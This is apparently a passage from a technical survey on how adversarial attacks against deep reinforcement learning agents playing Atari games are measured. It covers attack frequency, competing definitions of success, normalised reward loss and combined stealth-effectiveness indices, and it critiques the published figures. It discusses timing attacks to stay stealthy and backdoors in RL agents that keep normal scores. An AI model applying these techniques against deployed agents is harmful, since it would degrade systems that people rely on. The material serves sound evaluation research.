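Papers also count attacks over different stretches of play. Lin and colleagues reported that their strategically timed attack targeted 25 percent of the steps in an episode. But Sun and colleagues, who developed the critical point attack, reported that Lin's method targeted 6 steps (9.0 percent) in Pong and 5 steps (4.5 percent) in Breakout.

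These percentages come from different comparisons. The 25 percent is an average over several games, and attacking at that rate did as much damage as attacking every step. Sun and colleagues instead looked for the rate in each game that did as much damage as their own attack.

Sun and colleagues' counts also seem to cover only a single point in Pong (about 67 steps) or a single life in Breakout (about 111 steps). At that rate, a Pong game lost 21–0 would last about 1,400 steps, close to the roughly 1,250 implied by Kos and Song's experiments, so this reading is plausible. The table converts Sun and colleagues' counts to whole games on this assumption.

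| Attack on Pong | Attacks per point | Attacks per game | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategically timed | 6 | 126 | 9% |
| Antagonist | 3 | 63 | 4.5% |
| Critical point | 2 | 42 | 3% |

Sun and colleagues criticise Kos and Song's method for attacking about 120 observations per episode, and present their own critical point attack as needing only two steps. Counted in observations per episode, the critical point attack needs 42, which is about a third of Kos and Song's figure rather than a sixtieth. Even this comparison is rough, because the agents and definitions of success differ.

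A step should mean one decision by the agent, not one frame from the emulator. If the emulator repeats each action for four frames, 1,250 decisions take 5,000 frames. An attacker who perturbs 125 of those decisions has an attack frequency of 10 percent measured by decisions, but 2.5 percent measured by frames.

### Altered observations that the count can miss

A picture that the attacker alters on arrival stays in an Atari agent's stack for four decisions. Ten isolated alterations in a 1,000-step game therefore affect 1 percent of the pictures but 4 percent of the observations. Altering every fourth picture affects 25 percent of the pictures but every observation after the first few.

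An attacker who can rewrite the whole stack for a single decision and then restore the clean pictures leaves no such trace. Tekgul and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the attacker can read the agent's memory but not change it. Two papers that differ in this assumption can both report a frequency of 1 percent, even though one agent receives four times as many altered observations as the other.

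An attack's stated frequency doesn't show how much each picture changes or when the attacks can occur. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced SHIFT, an attack that uses an image-generating network to replace a picture with a realistic one that shows something different, such as a crossing without its pedestrians. They capped the attacks at a chosen fraction of the steps so far. With a cap of 25 percent, the tenth attack can't come before step 37, so the attacks can't all come in a quick burst at the start.

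SHIFT has two versions, which differ in what they show the agent between attacks. SHIFT-O shows the true picture, while SHIFT-I keeps generating pictures because the agent might detect a sudden return to the real game. These generated pictures do not steer the agent towards a bad action, and they do not count as attacks. At a stated frequency of 25 percent, an undefended agent's score on Freeway fell from 34.1 to 19.6 under SHIFT-O and to 6.2 under SHIFT-I. Some of SHIFT-I's advantage probably comes from the other 75 percent of steps, when the agent still receives generated pictures.

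### Four meanings of success

Li, Pan and Cambria remarked in 2022 that the field had no clear definition of a successful attack on a game-playing agent. Researchers use at least four:

- **Changed action.** The agent chooses a different action from the one it would have chosen on the clean observation.
- **Target action.** The agent takes the action that the attacker selected.
- **Changed next choice.** The attack also alters what the agent chooses at the following step.
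- **Goal state.** The game reaches a situation that the attacker specified.

Suppose an attacker perturbs 40 observations in a game of 1,000 steps, each time trying to make the agent take a specific action it would not have chosen. The agent's action changes 36 times and is the target action 28 times. In 20 cases the agent's next choice changes as well.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
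| Attack frequency | 40 / 1,000 | 4% |
| Success: changed action | 36 / 40 | 90% |
| Success: target action | 28 / 40 | 70% |
| Success: changed next choice | 20 / 40 | 50% |

A paper could truthfully report any of these success rates for the same game. The goal state is missing from the table because each series of attacks has a single outcome, so the attacker has to repeat the series many times to get a rate.

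The denominator can also differ. SHIFT's evaluation includes a "deviation rate", the share of all steps at which the agent's action changes. In the example it would be 36 out of 1,000, or 3.6 percent, although 90 percent of the attacks changed the action. While preparing a perturbation, Tekgul and colleagues measure its "fooling rate", which is how often it changes the agent's action on recorded observations. This rate predicts how often the perturbation will change an action during play, when the agent may encounter different observations.

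Counting changed actions is simple, but some changes do much more harm than others. Sun and colleagues compared SHIFT with earlier attacks in the game Freeway, against an agent whose defence tries to reconstruct the true picture. Rotating each picture by one degree changed 26.9 percent of the agent's actions and left it with a score of 27.2. SHIFT-O changed fewer actions, 22.8 percent, but left the agent with a lower score of 21.8.

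Li, Pan and Cambria's Pong results show why an attack's success rate should be reported with its frequency. Two attacks changed the agent's action every time they were used, but one was used at 56 percent of steps and left the agent with a score of −9.38, while the other was used at 15 percent and left it with −8.69. A third attack, used at only 4 percent of steps, succeeded 98 percent of the time and lowered the score to −11.44.

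When an agent chooses actions from a continuous range, it will almost never produce an exact target value. *SEBA* (2025), an attack on agents that learn from images, therefore sets a target interval for one component of the action, such as the force on one joint. The attack succeeds if the component falls inside that interval. A wider interval makes success easier, so the success rate means little unless the interval's width is also reported.

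Goal states need a tolerance for the same reason. Bai and colleagues count an attack on a robot arm as successful if the relevant object ends up within a small distance of the attacker's chosen position. Lin and colleagues' enchanting attack steers the agent towards a chosen screen, and they count it as successful if the distance between the final screen and the chosen one, divided by the image resolution, is within 1.

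That tolerance could be strict or very loose, depending on what "resolution" means. If it means the 84 pixels along one side and brightness runs from 0 to 255, the root-mean-square difference can be at most one grey level. If it means all 7,056 pixels, the difference can be up to 84 grey levels, and many screens from the same game would count as a match because most of the background never changes.

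### Success without an attack

Some agents sample their actions, so they can choose differently when they see the same observation twice. Take the earlier probabilities of 63, 23 and 14 percent for up, stay and down. Two independent draws differ with probability

$$1 - \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)^2 \approx 1 - (0.63^2 + 0.23^2 + 0.14^2) \approx 0.53 .$$

A perturbation of zero would therefore appear to change the action 53 percent of the time. If the target action were "down", it would also appear to produce that action 14 percent of the time.

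An evaluator can avoid sampling noise by comparing the agent's top-ranked action before and after the perturbation, or by measuring how much the perturbation raises the target action's probability. Kos and Song faced a similar problem when they mapped how an A3C agent's choice varied across slightly different images, so they sampled its action seven times for each image and recorded the most common one. This reduces the noise, but when two actions have nearly equal probabilities, the one recorded can still change by chance.

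Targeted attacks need a second baseline, because a perturbation that disrupts the agent will sometimes produce the target action by chance. With six actions, a random switch to one of the other five picks the target action one time in five. In the worked example, 36 random switches would give about 7 hits, far fewer than the attacker's 28.

The baseline success rate depends on what counts as a successful attack. Pong has six actions but only three distinct effects. If two actions produce each effect, switching at random from one "up" action to any of the other five moves the paddle down two times in five. One time in five, the switch is to the other "up" action, which counts as a changed action but moves the paddle the same way.

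*Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an attacker that delays an agent's rewards during training to try to make it stand still in certain situations in Pong and Breakout. The weaker methods used for comparison had success rates above zero, but these did not improve with more training, and the paper attributes them essentially to chance.

A baseline of one in five is too low if the target is the agent's second choice. Almost any perturbation that stops the agent from taking its first choice is likely to make it take its second, so a high success rate is weak evidence that the attacker controls which action the agent takes. A fairer baseline would be how often the agent takes the target action under an untargeted perturbation of the same size, applied at the same steps.

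When attacks are rare, the success rate is estimated from few attempts. With 28 successes in 40 independent attempts, a 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 55 to 82 percent. Attacks at neighbouring steps are not independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. In an episode with two attacks, the success rate can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent, and if no step meets the timing rule, there are no attacks and the rate is undefined. Pooling the attacks from many episodes solves both problems.

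### Cancelling attacks that leave the next choice unchanged

Li and colleagues built one of these definitions of success into the ATS-O2A attack itself. Once the timing function selects a step, a "state-based" check decides whether the attack is worthwhile:

1. The agent takes its normal action $a_t$, and the attacker records what it would choose next, $a_{t+1}$.
2. From the original situation, the agent takes the target action $a'_t$ instead, and the attacker records the next choice that follows, $a'_{t+1}$.
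3. If the two next choices are the same, the attacker cancels the attack and the game continues from the normal outcome. If they differ, the attack goes ahead.

The idea is that an attack has little lasting influence if the agent would make the same next choice anyway.

To compare the two outcomes, the attacker has to play from the same state twice. This is easy in an emulator that can save and restore a game, but Tekgul and colleagues assume that a realistic attacker can't return to an earlier state. An attacker in a live game would need a second copy of the game in the same state, or a model that predicts what each action will do. Li and colleagues' pseudo-code omits the step that restores the state. It executes the normal action and then the target action, so a programmer who followed it literally would test the target action one step too late.

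The pseudo-code also executes the target action directly, without computing a perturbation and testing whether it makes the agent choose that action. The check therefore tests what would happen if the attack worked. With the 70 percent success rate from the example, the agent would do something else in three out of ten approved attacks. Li and colleagues' published scores vary with the perturbation method, so their evaluation must have used real perturbations somewhere, but the pseudo-code doesn't show where.

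The agent's next choice is also an unreliable sign of harm. If the ball is approaching above the paddle and the attacker forces the paddle down, the agent would choose up at the next step with or without the attack. The check therefore cancels the attack, even though the lost movement could make the paddle miss. When the ball is far away, a forced move down may lead the agent to move back up. The check then approves the attack because the agent's next choice has changed, although the attack does no harm. The timing function should filter out some of these harmless attacks, but it can't restore the harmful ones that the check cancels.

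Wu and colleagues note that an attack's effects may take several steps to appear, which makes its effectiveness harder to evaluate. Looking further ahead, as the critical point attack does, would help. Another problem arises when an agent samples its actions, because its two next choices can differ by chance and let a useless attack through.

The check also makes the reported rates ambiguous. Suppose the timing function selects 40 steps in a 1,000-step game, the agent's next choice changes in 20 of them, and the attacker cancels the other 20. If success means changing the agent's choice, counting the cancelled attacks gives an attack frequency of 4% and a success rate of 50%, while excluding them gives 2% and 100%.

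| Counting rule | Attack frequency | Success rate (changed next choice) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out cancelled attempts | 2% | 100% |
| Include cancelled attempts | 4% | 50% |

The game is the same in both rows. Li and colleagues' algorithm outputs an attack rate and a success rate, but they don't say whether cancelled attempts count toward either one. They report success rates above 90 percent in most cases. This could mean that the attacker cancelled few attempts, or that they left cancelled attempts out of the count and the remaining failures came from perturbations that didn't work.

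If the attacker first checks, on a separate copy of the game, whether a perturbation would change the agent's next choice, cancelled attempts never reach the victim and can reasonably be left out of the frequency. The success rate then needs a different test, such as whether the agent took the target action, because every remaining attempt has already passed that check. If a paper reports how many steps the timing rule selected, how many attempts the attacker cancelled and how many observations it perturbed, readers can calculate the rates with or without the cancelled attempts.

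## Measuring the damage: change in cumulative reward

An attack can change the agent's action at every attempt and still cost it almost nothing, so papers also measure how far the score falls. Raw scores are hard to compare between games, because a loss of 30 points is most of the possible damage in Pong and very little in Ms. Pac-Man. Reward change puts the loss on a common scale:

$$\text{reward change} = \frac{R_{\text{normal}} - R_{\text{attacked}}}{R_{\text{normal}} - R_{\text{lowest}}} .$$

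A value of 0 means the attack left the agent's score unchanged, and a value of 1 means the score fell to the lowest on the scale. The value is negative if an attack raises the score, as the "helpful" attacks of Hussenot and colleagues did.

In one of the three Pong attacks that Li, Pan and Cambria compared, the agent finished at −9.38. On a scale from 21 down to −21, the reward change is

$$\frac{21 - (-9.38)}{21 - (-21)} = \frac{30.38}{42} \approx 0.72 .$$

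The other two attacks come out at 0.71 and 0.77.

The agent's average score over unattacked games is a safer choice for the top of the scale than the highest possible score. Li, Pan and Cambria use the highest possible score, which is 21 in Pong, but a trained agent in their paper averaged only 17.91 without an attack, which is already a reward change of 0.07 on their scale. Li and colleagues use the maximum of the normal rewards, which causes the same problem if it means the agent's best game.

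### Where the scale should end

Li and colleagues set the lowest reward at −21 for Pong and 0 for their other four games. An agent that presses buttons at random usually scores higher. Mnih and colleagues published random-play scores for 49 Atari games in 2015, and *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) reproduces them. The table compares these random-play scores with the scores that Li and colleagues report for three attacks, all using the fast gradient sign method.

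| Game and agent | No attack | Evenly spread | Strategically timed | ATS-O2A | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, DQN | 21 | −17 | −21 | −21 | −20.7 |
| Pong, A2C | 21 | −18 | −21 | −21 | −20.7 |
| Breakout, DQN | 349 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Breakout, A2C | 400 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Qbert, DQN | 5,372 | 200 | 0 | 100 | 163.9 |
| Qbert, A2C | 5,445 | 150 | 75 | 50 | 163.9 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | 1,784 | 380 | 350 | 10 | 307.3 |
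| Ms. Pac-Man, A2C | 2,236 | 320 | 270 | 380 | 307.3 |
| Space Invaders, DQN | 719 | 260 | 145 | 310 | 148 |
| Space Invaders, A2C | 906 | 260 | 210 | 60 | 148 |

In Space Invaders, the evenly spread attack cut the DQN agent's score by 64 percent, from 719 to 260. This was still 112 points above random play, so the agent may have kept some of its skill. The comparison with random play is rough because random-play scores depend on settings such as episode length, which can differ between papers.

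Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, uses the same kind of formula, with a fixed minimum score for each game, and reports that a Carlini–Wagner attack had an impact of 0.57 on Time Pilot and 0.98 on BankHeist. Both attacked agents were playing at close to a random level, although the impact values make the BankHeist attack look far more damaging. The agents scored 4,090 on Time Pilot and 15 on BankHeist, while random play scores 3,568 and 14.2.

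The published figures for Time Pilot imply a floor of 0 and a normal score of about 9,440. On that scale, an agent reduced exactly to random play would have an impact of only 0.62. Using the random-play score as the lowest reward gives a different picture:

| Attack | Reward change, floor of 0 | Reward change, random-play floor |
|---|---|---|
| Time Pilot, Carlini–Wagner | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| BankHeist, Carlini–Wagner | 0.98 | 1.00 |
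| Space Invaders, DQN, evenly spread | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN, ATS-O2A | 0.99 | 1.20 |

With this floor, a value of 1 means the agent has lost all the advantage it gained from training. A value above 1 means it does worse than random play, which suggests the attacker is steering it towards bad moves. The choice of floor makes little difference in Pong, where random play scores −20.7.

Random-play scores are also easy to share between papers. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses the values from 2015 as fixed references. Random-play scores don't suit an agent that is barely better than random, because the denominator is then close to zero and a small change in score can produce a huge reward change.

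### When every attack reaches the floor

In Pong and Breakout, all three attacks reduced the agents' reward to the minimum or close to it. Change in reward can't rank attacks that all do this much damage, even if one of them strikes much more often than the others.

*Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022) describes the same problem. All three of its attacks nearly disabled agents that had not been trained to resist attacks. The attacks differed clearly only against agents with such training, and they differed more in Space Invaders than in Boxing, a simpler game.

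Where the scores in Li and colleagues' table differ, their own attack, ATS-O2A, is not always the most damaging. The DQN agent in Space Invaders scored 310 points under ATS-O2A and 145 under the strategically timed attack. The A2C agent in Ms. Pac-Man scored 380 and 270 under the same two attacks. The evenly spread attack also did more damage than ATS-O2A in both cases. ATS-O2A produced the lowest score, without a tie, in three of the ten rows.

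An attack that intervenes less often may well leave the agent with more reward, so these gaps don't prove that ATS-O2A is the weaker attack. But the table gives only mixed support to the idea that a policy trained to lose picks the most damaging actions. A direct test would force different target actions at the same steps and compare the resulting scores.

Researchers can avoid saturation by weakening the attacks until their results differ. Mohan and colleagues test each attack at five budgets from 0 to 0.05, plot the agent's average reward against the budget, and measure the area under the curve. They divide that area by the area for the unattacked agent, so 1 means no loss. In their moon-landing game, projected gradient descent gave 0.59 for one agent and 0.85 for another.

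Because this ratio doesn't subtract a lowest reward, it is hard to interpret when the agent is weak or rewards are negative. A third agent had ratios between 1.28 and 1.47 under attack, as though the attacks had helped it. Mohan and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, since the agent was close to a random baseline to begin with and small perturbations sometimes acted as noise that improved its play.

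### Harm without a lower score

Reward change measures how much reward the agent loses, but the attacker may want something else. In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) give the attacker its own reward and note that maximising it often, but not always, means minimising the victim's. For example, if an attacker lures a delivery robot to a chosen street and the robot still delivers on time, the attacker has succeeded but the reward change is 0.

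Backdoor researchers even treat an unchanged score as a sign of a good attack. A backdoor attacker interferes with training so that the finished agent takes a fixed action whenever it sees a certain trigger. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines stealth as keeping the agent's reward in ordinary situations close to that of an agent without the backdoor.

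The attack in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) achieved this on DQN agents playing Qbert and Breakout, with a success rate above 90 percent and little or no loss of reward in normal play. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, agents with the backdoor averaged 3,292 in normal play and agents without it averaged 2,085, so a defender who compared only scores would have preferred the compromised agents.

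The measure can also miss harm that comes late. If an evaluator stops each episode after a fixed number of steps, the measure excludes any loss after that point. Discounting still counts later losses but gives them less weight. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (2026), for instance, measures damage in discounted reward. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a point lost 500 steps into an episode counts as less than a hundredth of a point.

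In games with a winner and a loser, the size of the reward change may not reflect whether the attack changed the outcome. If an attack turns a 21–20 win at Pong into a 20–21 loss, the margin moves by 2 points, or 0.05 on the 42-point scale. If it turns a 21–0 win into a 21–20 win, the margin moves by 20 points, or 0.48, but the agent still wins.

A mean score also doesn't show how results vary between games. An agent with a mean score of −9.38 could be losing every game by about 9 points, or losing 72 percent of its games 21–0 and winning the rest 21–0. Its win rate would be 0 in the first case and 28 percent in the second. Mohan and colleagues' software can also report the average over the worst episodes, known as conditional value at risk, which would distinguish the two cases.

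### Fixing the damage in advance

Most attackers fix a perturbation budget and measure how much reward the agent loses. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott and colleagues instead choose how much reward should remain achievable and adjust the perturbation to match.

The aim is to train agents under attack without making the task impossible. One example is an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. In open country, the agent can recover even if the attacker hides almost everything from it. On the bridge, the same perturbation makes crossing virtually impossible, and the agent learns nothing from trying. A fixed perturbation budget is therefore too strong in some places or too weak in others.

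Their attacks must leave a share $\alpha$ of the gap between normal and worst-case reward within reach:

$$Q_{\text{attacked}}(s,a) \;\geq\; Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(Q_{\text{normal}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big).$$

For example, suppose the expected reward is 10,000 without an attack and 2,000 under the worst permitted attack. An $\alpha$ of 0.6 then requires that an expected reward of at least 6,800 remain achievable. If a drop to 2,000 counts as a reward change of 1, the change allowed here is at most 0.4, or $1-\alpha$.

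This scale ends at the worst result that a permitted attack can cause, not at the game's lowest score. The guarantee applies to the reward that an agent adapted to the attack could earn, and the agent actually under attack may earn less. Neither the worst attack nor the best response to it is known for a large network, so Schott and colleagues estimate both using a slowly updated copy of the agent. A second network predicts the future reward for different perturbation sizes. At each step, the attacker compares 40 sizes and finds the largest that meets the target, then draws the actual size at random from a range based on that size.

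Schott and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, using three training seeds and 20 episodes per evaluation. Lowering $\alpha$ increased the average perturbation and reduced the reward, as intended. As $\alpha$ approached 1, the robot's performance returned to normal.

Holding the damage constant can also make attacks easier to compare. If two attacks each cause 40 percent of the possible loss in reward, the better one needs fewer or smaller perturbations. Sun and colleagues took much the same approach in their critical point comparison, counting the steps each attack needed for a similar effect.

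### Averages, minimums and random noise

Li and colleagues describe their attacked scores as the "minimum reward (average of 10 episodes)". This could mean that they averaged ten games at each attack frequency and reported the lowest average, or that they reported the lowest single game.

The attacked scores seem to come from single games. Every score in Qbert is a multiple of 25, and so are all six attacked scores in the table, which would be unlikely if they were averages of ten games. The attacked scores are all multiples of 10 in Ms. Pac-Man and multiples of 5 in Space Invaders, which also matches how those games award points. The normal scores for these games, such as 5,372 and 719, don't fit the pattern and are probably averages.

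Comparing an agent's average score in normal play with its minimum score under attack exaggerates the damage. Suppose an agent that normally averages 719 averages 400 under attack, with a standard deviation of 150. With a floor of 0, the reward change is 0.44. The lowest score in ten such games would typically be around 170, which gives a reward change of 0.76. If the Space Invaders score of 260 is also a minimum, the agent's average under attack was higher than 260, and so even further above random play.

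Reporting a minimum makes more sense when the attacker can choose it. An attacker can't choose the luckiest of ten games but may be able to choose the best of several searches for a perturbation. Projected gradient descent often starts its search from a random point, and an unlucky start can make an attack look weak. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) therefore repeats the search from five starting points and reports the lowest success rate of the agents under attack. This lowered the rate by 3 to 8 percentage points compared with a single start.

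An average over more games is more precise. With a standard deviation of 150 points, the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 107 points either side of the average for ten games and about 43 for 50 games. By this standard, many of the differences in Li and colleagues' table could be due to chance. In Korkmaz's Time Pilot results, seven ways of changing the image had impacts between 0.57 and 0.66, but the standard errors ranged from 0.15 to 0.27, so it is unclear which did the most damage.

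Training the same network again from a different random seed can produce an agent that is easier or harder to attack. Playing more games with the same agent doesn't measure this variation. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, the average success rate under attack ranged from 94.6 to 95.1 percent across three seeds, but the success rate in the worst test condition ranged from 72.5 to 84.2 percent.

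*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports 95 percent confidence intervals from 50 episodes, along with the interquartile mean, which averages the results after dropping the best and worst quarters. This keeps a few odd games from distorting the comparison, but it can also hide the worst games, which may matter most for safety. If an attack causes a disaster in one game out of five and does nothing in the others, the interquartile mean will show almost no damage.

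An evaluator also needs to know how much damage random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbation would do. If an agent's score falls from 719 to 600 under noise and to 260 under attack, the attacker's choice of perturbation accounts for 340 of the 459 lost points. If the attack perturbs only selected steps, the evaluator should apply the noise at those same steps.

Random noise with the same limit $\varepsilon$ as an attack can still be smaller on average. The fast gradient sign method usually shifts every value by the full $\varepsilon$, whereas noise drawn uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ shifts values by half as much on average. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tests several kinds of noise, including noise that shifts every value by exactly $\varepsilon$ in a random direction and noise that drifts gradually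 from step to step. It uses the most damaging kind at each budget as the baseline.

Random noise often lowers reward only slightly. In several tests in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, it reduced one simulated robot's discounted reward of about 269 by 0.3 to 5.5 points. Simple changes to the whole image can be a much harder baseline to beat. Korkmaz found that shifting the Pong screen by two pixels along one axis and one along the other lowered the agent's score to −21, without any knowledge of its network. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which needs that knowledge, lowered it to −20.8.

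## Joint indices of stealth and effectiveness

One attack may do more damage while another strikes less often, so ranking them means weighing effectiveness against stealth. In *Deep-Attack* (2022), Li, Pan and Cambria combined attack frequency, success rate and reward change into a single index. *ATS-O2A*, which Yang Li and Quan Pan also worked on, used nearly the same index a year later and called it $F$.

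### Two versions of one formula

Let $s$ be the success rate, $f$ the attack frequency and $d$ the reward change. The *Deep-Attack* index is

$$\alpha\,(s-f) + (1-\alpha)\,d .$$

Li, Pan and Cambria call $s-f$ the short-term reward and $d$ the long-term reward, and they set $\alpha$ to 0.5. Li and colleagues built the equal weights into their formula:

$$F = 0.5\,\big[(s-f) + d\big].$$

With these settings the two formulas are identical, but their inputs differ. In *Deep-Attack*, an attack succeeds if it changes the agent's action, while the pseudo-code of *ATS-O2A* requires a change in the agent's next choice. The two papers also define the top of the reward scale differently, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean the same thing in both.

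Li, Pan and Cambria illustrate their index with three attacks on a Pong agent:

| Final score | Success rate | Attack frequency | $s-f$ | $d$ | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −9.38 | 100% | 56% | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| −8.69 | 100% | 15% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| −11.44 | 98% | 4% | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

The index for the first attack is $0.5 \times (0.44 + 0.72) = 0.58$. The final score alone would rank this attack above the second, even though it perturbs almost four times as many steps. The index ranks it below the second, which seems right.

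These attacks are easy to rank, however. The third is best on both components, so it ranks first whatever the weights, and the second beats the first for any $\alpha$ above about 0.02. The formula in the paper rounds each ratio down to one decimal place, which would give 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8 and tie the second and third attacks. Li, Pan and Cambria evidently left out the rounding when making the table.

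Rearranging the formula makes the scores easier to read:

$$F = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-s) + f + (1-d)\big].$$

The index is 1 minus half the sum of three shortfalls: the share of attacks that failed, the share of steps attacked and the share of the reward that the agent kept. At $F = 0.95$, the shortfalls add up to 0.10, so the success rate must be at least 90 percent, the frequency at most 10 percent and the reward change at least 0.90. At $F = 0.5$, the shortfalls add up to 1, and very different attacks can have the same score.

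### Scores on five games

Li and colleagues compared three timing rules and three ways of building the perturbation. Each score below is $F$ averaged over several attack frequencies. "Evenly spread" is the attack they call uniform, and PGD is projected gradient descent.

Scores against DQN agents:

| Timing | Perturbation | Pong | Breakout | Qbert | Ms. Pac-Man | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
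| Evenly spread | Carlini–Wagner | 0.371 | 0.637 | 0.576 | 0.317 | 0.285 |
| Evenly spread | One step | 0.611 | 0.621 | 0.629 | 0.526 | 0.474 |
| Evenly spread | PGD | 0.653 | 0.712 | 0.693 | 0.550 | 0.555 |
| Strategically timed | Carlini–Wagner | 0.822 | 0.573 | 0.785 | 0.644 | 0.308 |
| Strategically timed | One step | 0.587 | 0.779 | 0.481 | 0.550 | 0.360 |
| Strategically timed | PGD | 0.886 | 0.795 | 0.922 | 0.573 | 0.664 |
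| ATS-O2A | Carlini–Wagner | 0.951 | 0.977 | 0.950 | 0.679 | 0.687 |
| ATS-O2A | One step | 0.861 | 0.886 | 0.650 | 0.631 | 0.510 |
| ATS-O2A | PGD | 0.951 | 0.971 | 0.947 | 0.677 | 0.718 |

Scores against A2C agents:

| Timing | Perturbation | Pong | Breakout | Qbert | Ms. Pac-Man | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | Carlini–Wagner | 0.426 | 0.498 | 0.514 | 0.432 | 0.246 |
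| Evenly spread | One step | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.630 | 0.481 | 0.522 |
| Evenly spread | PGD | 0.677 | 0.705 | 0.683 | 0.560 | 0.576 |
| Strategically timed | Carlini–Wagner | 0.364 | 0.320 | 0.212 | 0.030 | 0.117 |
| Strategically timed | One step | 0.359 | 0.372 | 0.377 | 0.027 | 0.224 |
| Strategically timed | PGD | 0.524 | 0.373 | 0.714 | 0.393 | 0.612 |
| ATS-O2A | Carlini–Wagner | 0.765 | 0.653 | 0.704 | 0.384 | 0.411 |
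| ATS-O2A | One step | 0.553 | 0.609 | 0.641 | 0.193 | 0.400 |
| ATS-O2A | PGD | 0.887 | 0.902 | 0.884 | 0.483 | 0.618 |

Against DQN agents, ATS-O2A beat the evenly spread attack in all 15 comparisons. Its best scores with Carlini–Wagner were 0.977 on Breakout and 0.951 on Pong. The Breakout score implies an average success rate of at least 95 percent and an average frequency below 5 percent.

The A2C results are mixed. ATS-O2A lost to the evenly spread attack on Ms. Pac-Man with all three perturbation methods. With the one-step method, it also lost on Pong and Space Invaders and tied on Breakout. The one-step gap on Ms. Pac-Man is large (0.193 against 0.481), although Li and colleagues describe ATS-O2A's scores on that game as slightly lower. Over the five games, the evenly spread attack averages 0.567 with the one-step method and ATS-O2A averages 0.479, so by this index an attacker limited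 to one gradient step would have done better on average against the A2C agents without a timing rule.

Li and colleagues suggest that A2C agents are more robust than DQN agents. Lin and colleagues found that A3C also held up better than DQN in most of their games, though not in Pong. Against A2C agents, the strategically timed attack did much worse than the evenly spread one. The threshold, which was apparently the same for DQN and A2C agents, is a likelier cause than robustness, since both attacks targeted the same A2C agents. An A2C agent that strongly prefers one action at most steps would trigger the rule almost constantly.

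Their minimum rewards fit this explanation. The strategically timed attack with the one-step method cut the A2C agent's Ms. Pac-Man score from 2,236 to 270, a reward change of 0.88, yet its $F$ was only 0.027. If both figures came from the same frequency setting, the success rate would have been about 82 percentage points below the attack frequency. They may well come from different settings, because $F$ is an average and the reward is a minimum. Averaging over settings can also make an attack look weaker than it is, because an attacker would choose the best setting.

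### Hard cases for the index

Some invented attacks show what $F$ can't tell apart:

| Attack | $s$ | $f$ | $d$ | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes at every step and ruins the game | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Strikes once in 1,000 steps and does no harm | 100% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.4995 |
| Strikes once in 1,000 steps and costs 1% of the reward | 100% | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.5045 |
| Strikes often and usually succeeds | 90% | 50% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
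| Strikes rarely and succeeds half the time | 50% | 10% | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The first attack eliminates the agent's reward and the second has no effect on it, but their scores differ by only 0.0005. If the second, rarer attack reduced the reward by 1 percent, it would rank ahead of the first.

The last two rows show the effect of counting success towards stealth. Li and colleagues' measure of stealthiness, $s-f$, is 0.4 in both rows, but one attacker alters five times as many observations as the other. A detector that checks each observation therefore has five times as many chances to catch that attacker, whether or not the perturbations fool the agent.

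The index ignores the size of the perturbation. An attacker who blacks out the screen gets the same score as one who changes it imperceptibly, provided the agent responds in the same way. The index is also undefined when there are no attacks, because the success rate is then zero divided by zero. Setting the success rate to 0 in this case gives an idle attacker a score of 0, while setting it to 100 percent gives a score of 0.5, the same as for an attacker who ruins the game by attacking at every step.

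The rule for counting cancelled attempts also has a large effect on $F$. Depending on the rule, the game in the earlier example could yield a frequency of 2 percent with 100 percent success, which contributes 0.49 to $F$, or 4 percent with 50 percent success, which contributes 0.23. The difference of 0.26 is larger than ATS-O2A's lead over the strategically timed attack in 19 of the 30 comparisons.

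Li, Pan and Cambria attribute the "uniform" attack, which both papers use, to Huang and colleagues, who attacked at every step. Under the formula, an attack at every step can't score above 0.5, because its frequency is 100 percent. The uniform attack scores higher than that in 13 of Li, Pan and Cambria's 15 results and in 21 of the 30 in *ATS-O2A*. Its score of 0.81 on Pong would require a frequency of at most about 38 percent. Both papers must therefore have used uniform attacks spread over only part of the episode, so an attack that beats them wouldn't necessarily beat an attack at every step.

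### The score of an idle attacker

The *Deep-Attack* results cover five games, all with DQN agents. The last row gives the probable score of an attacker that never attacks, and is not in the paper's comparison of attacks.

| Timing | Perturbation | Pong | Boxing | Fishing Derby | Ms. Pac-Man | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | One step | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
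| Evenly spread | PGD | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Evenly spread | Carlini–Wagner | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Strategically timed | One step | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Strategically timed | PGD | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
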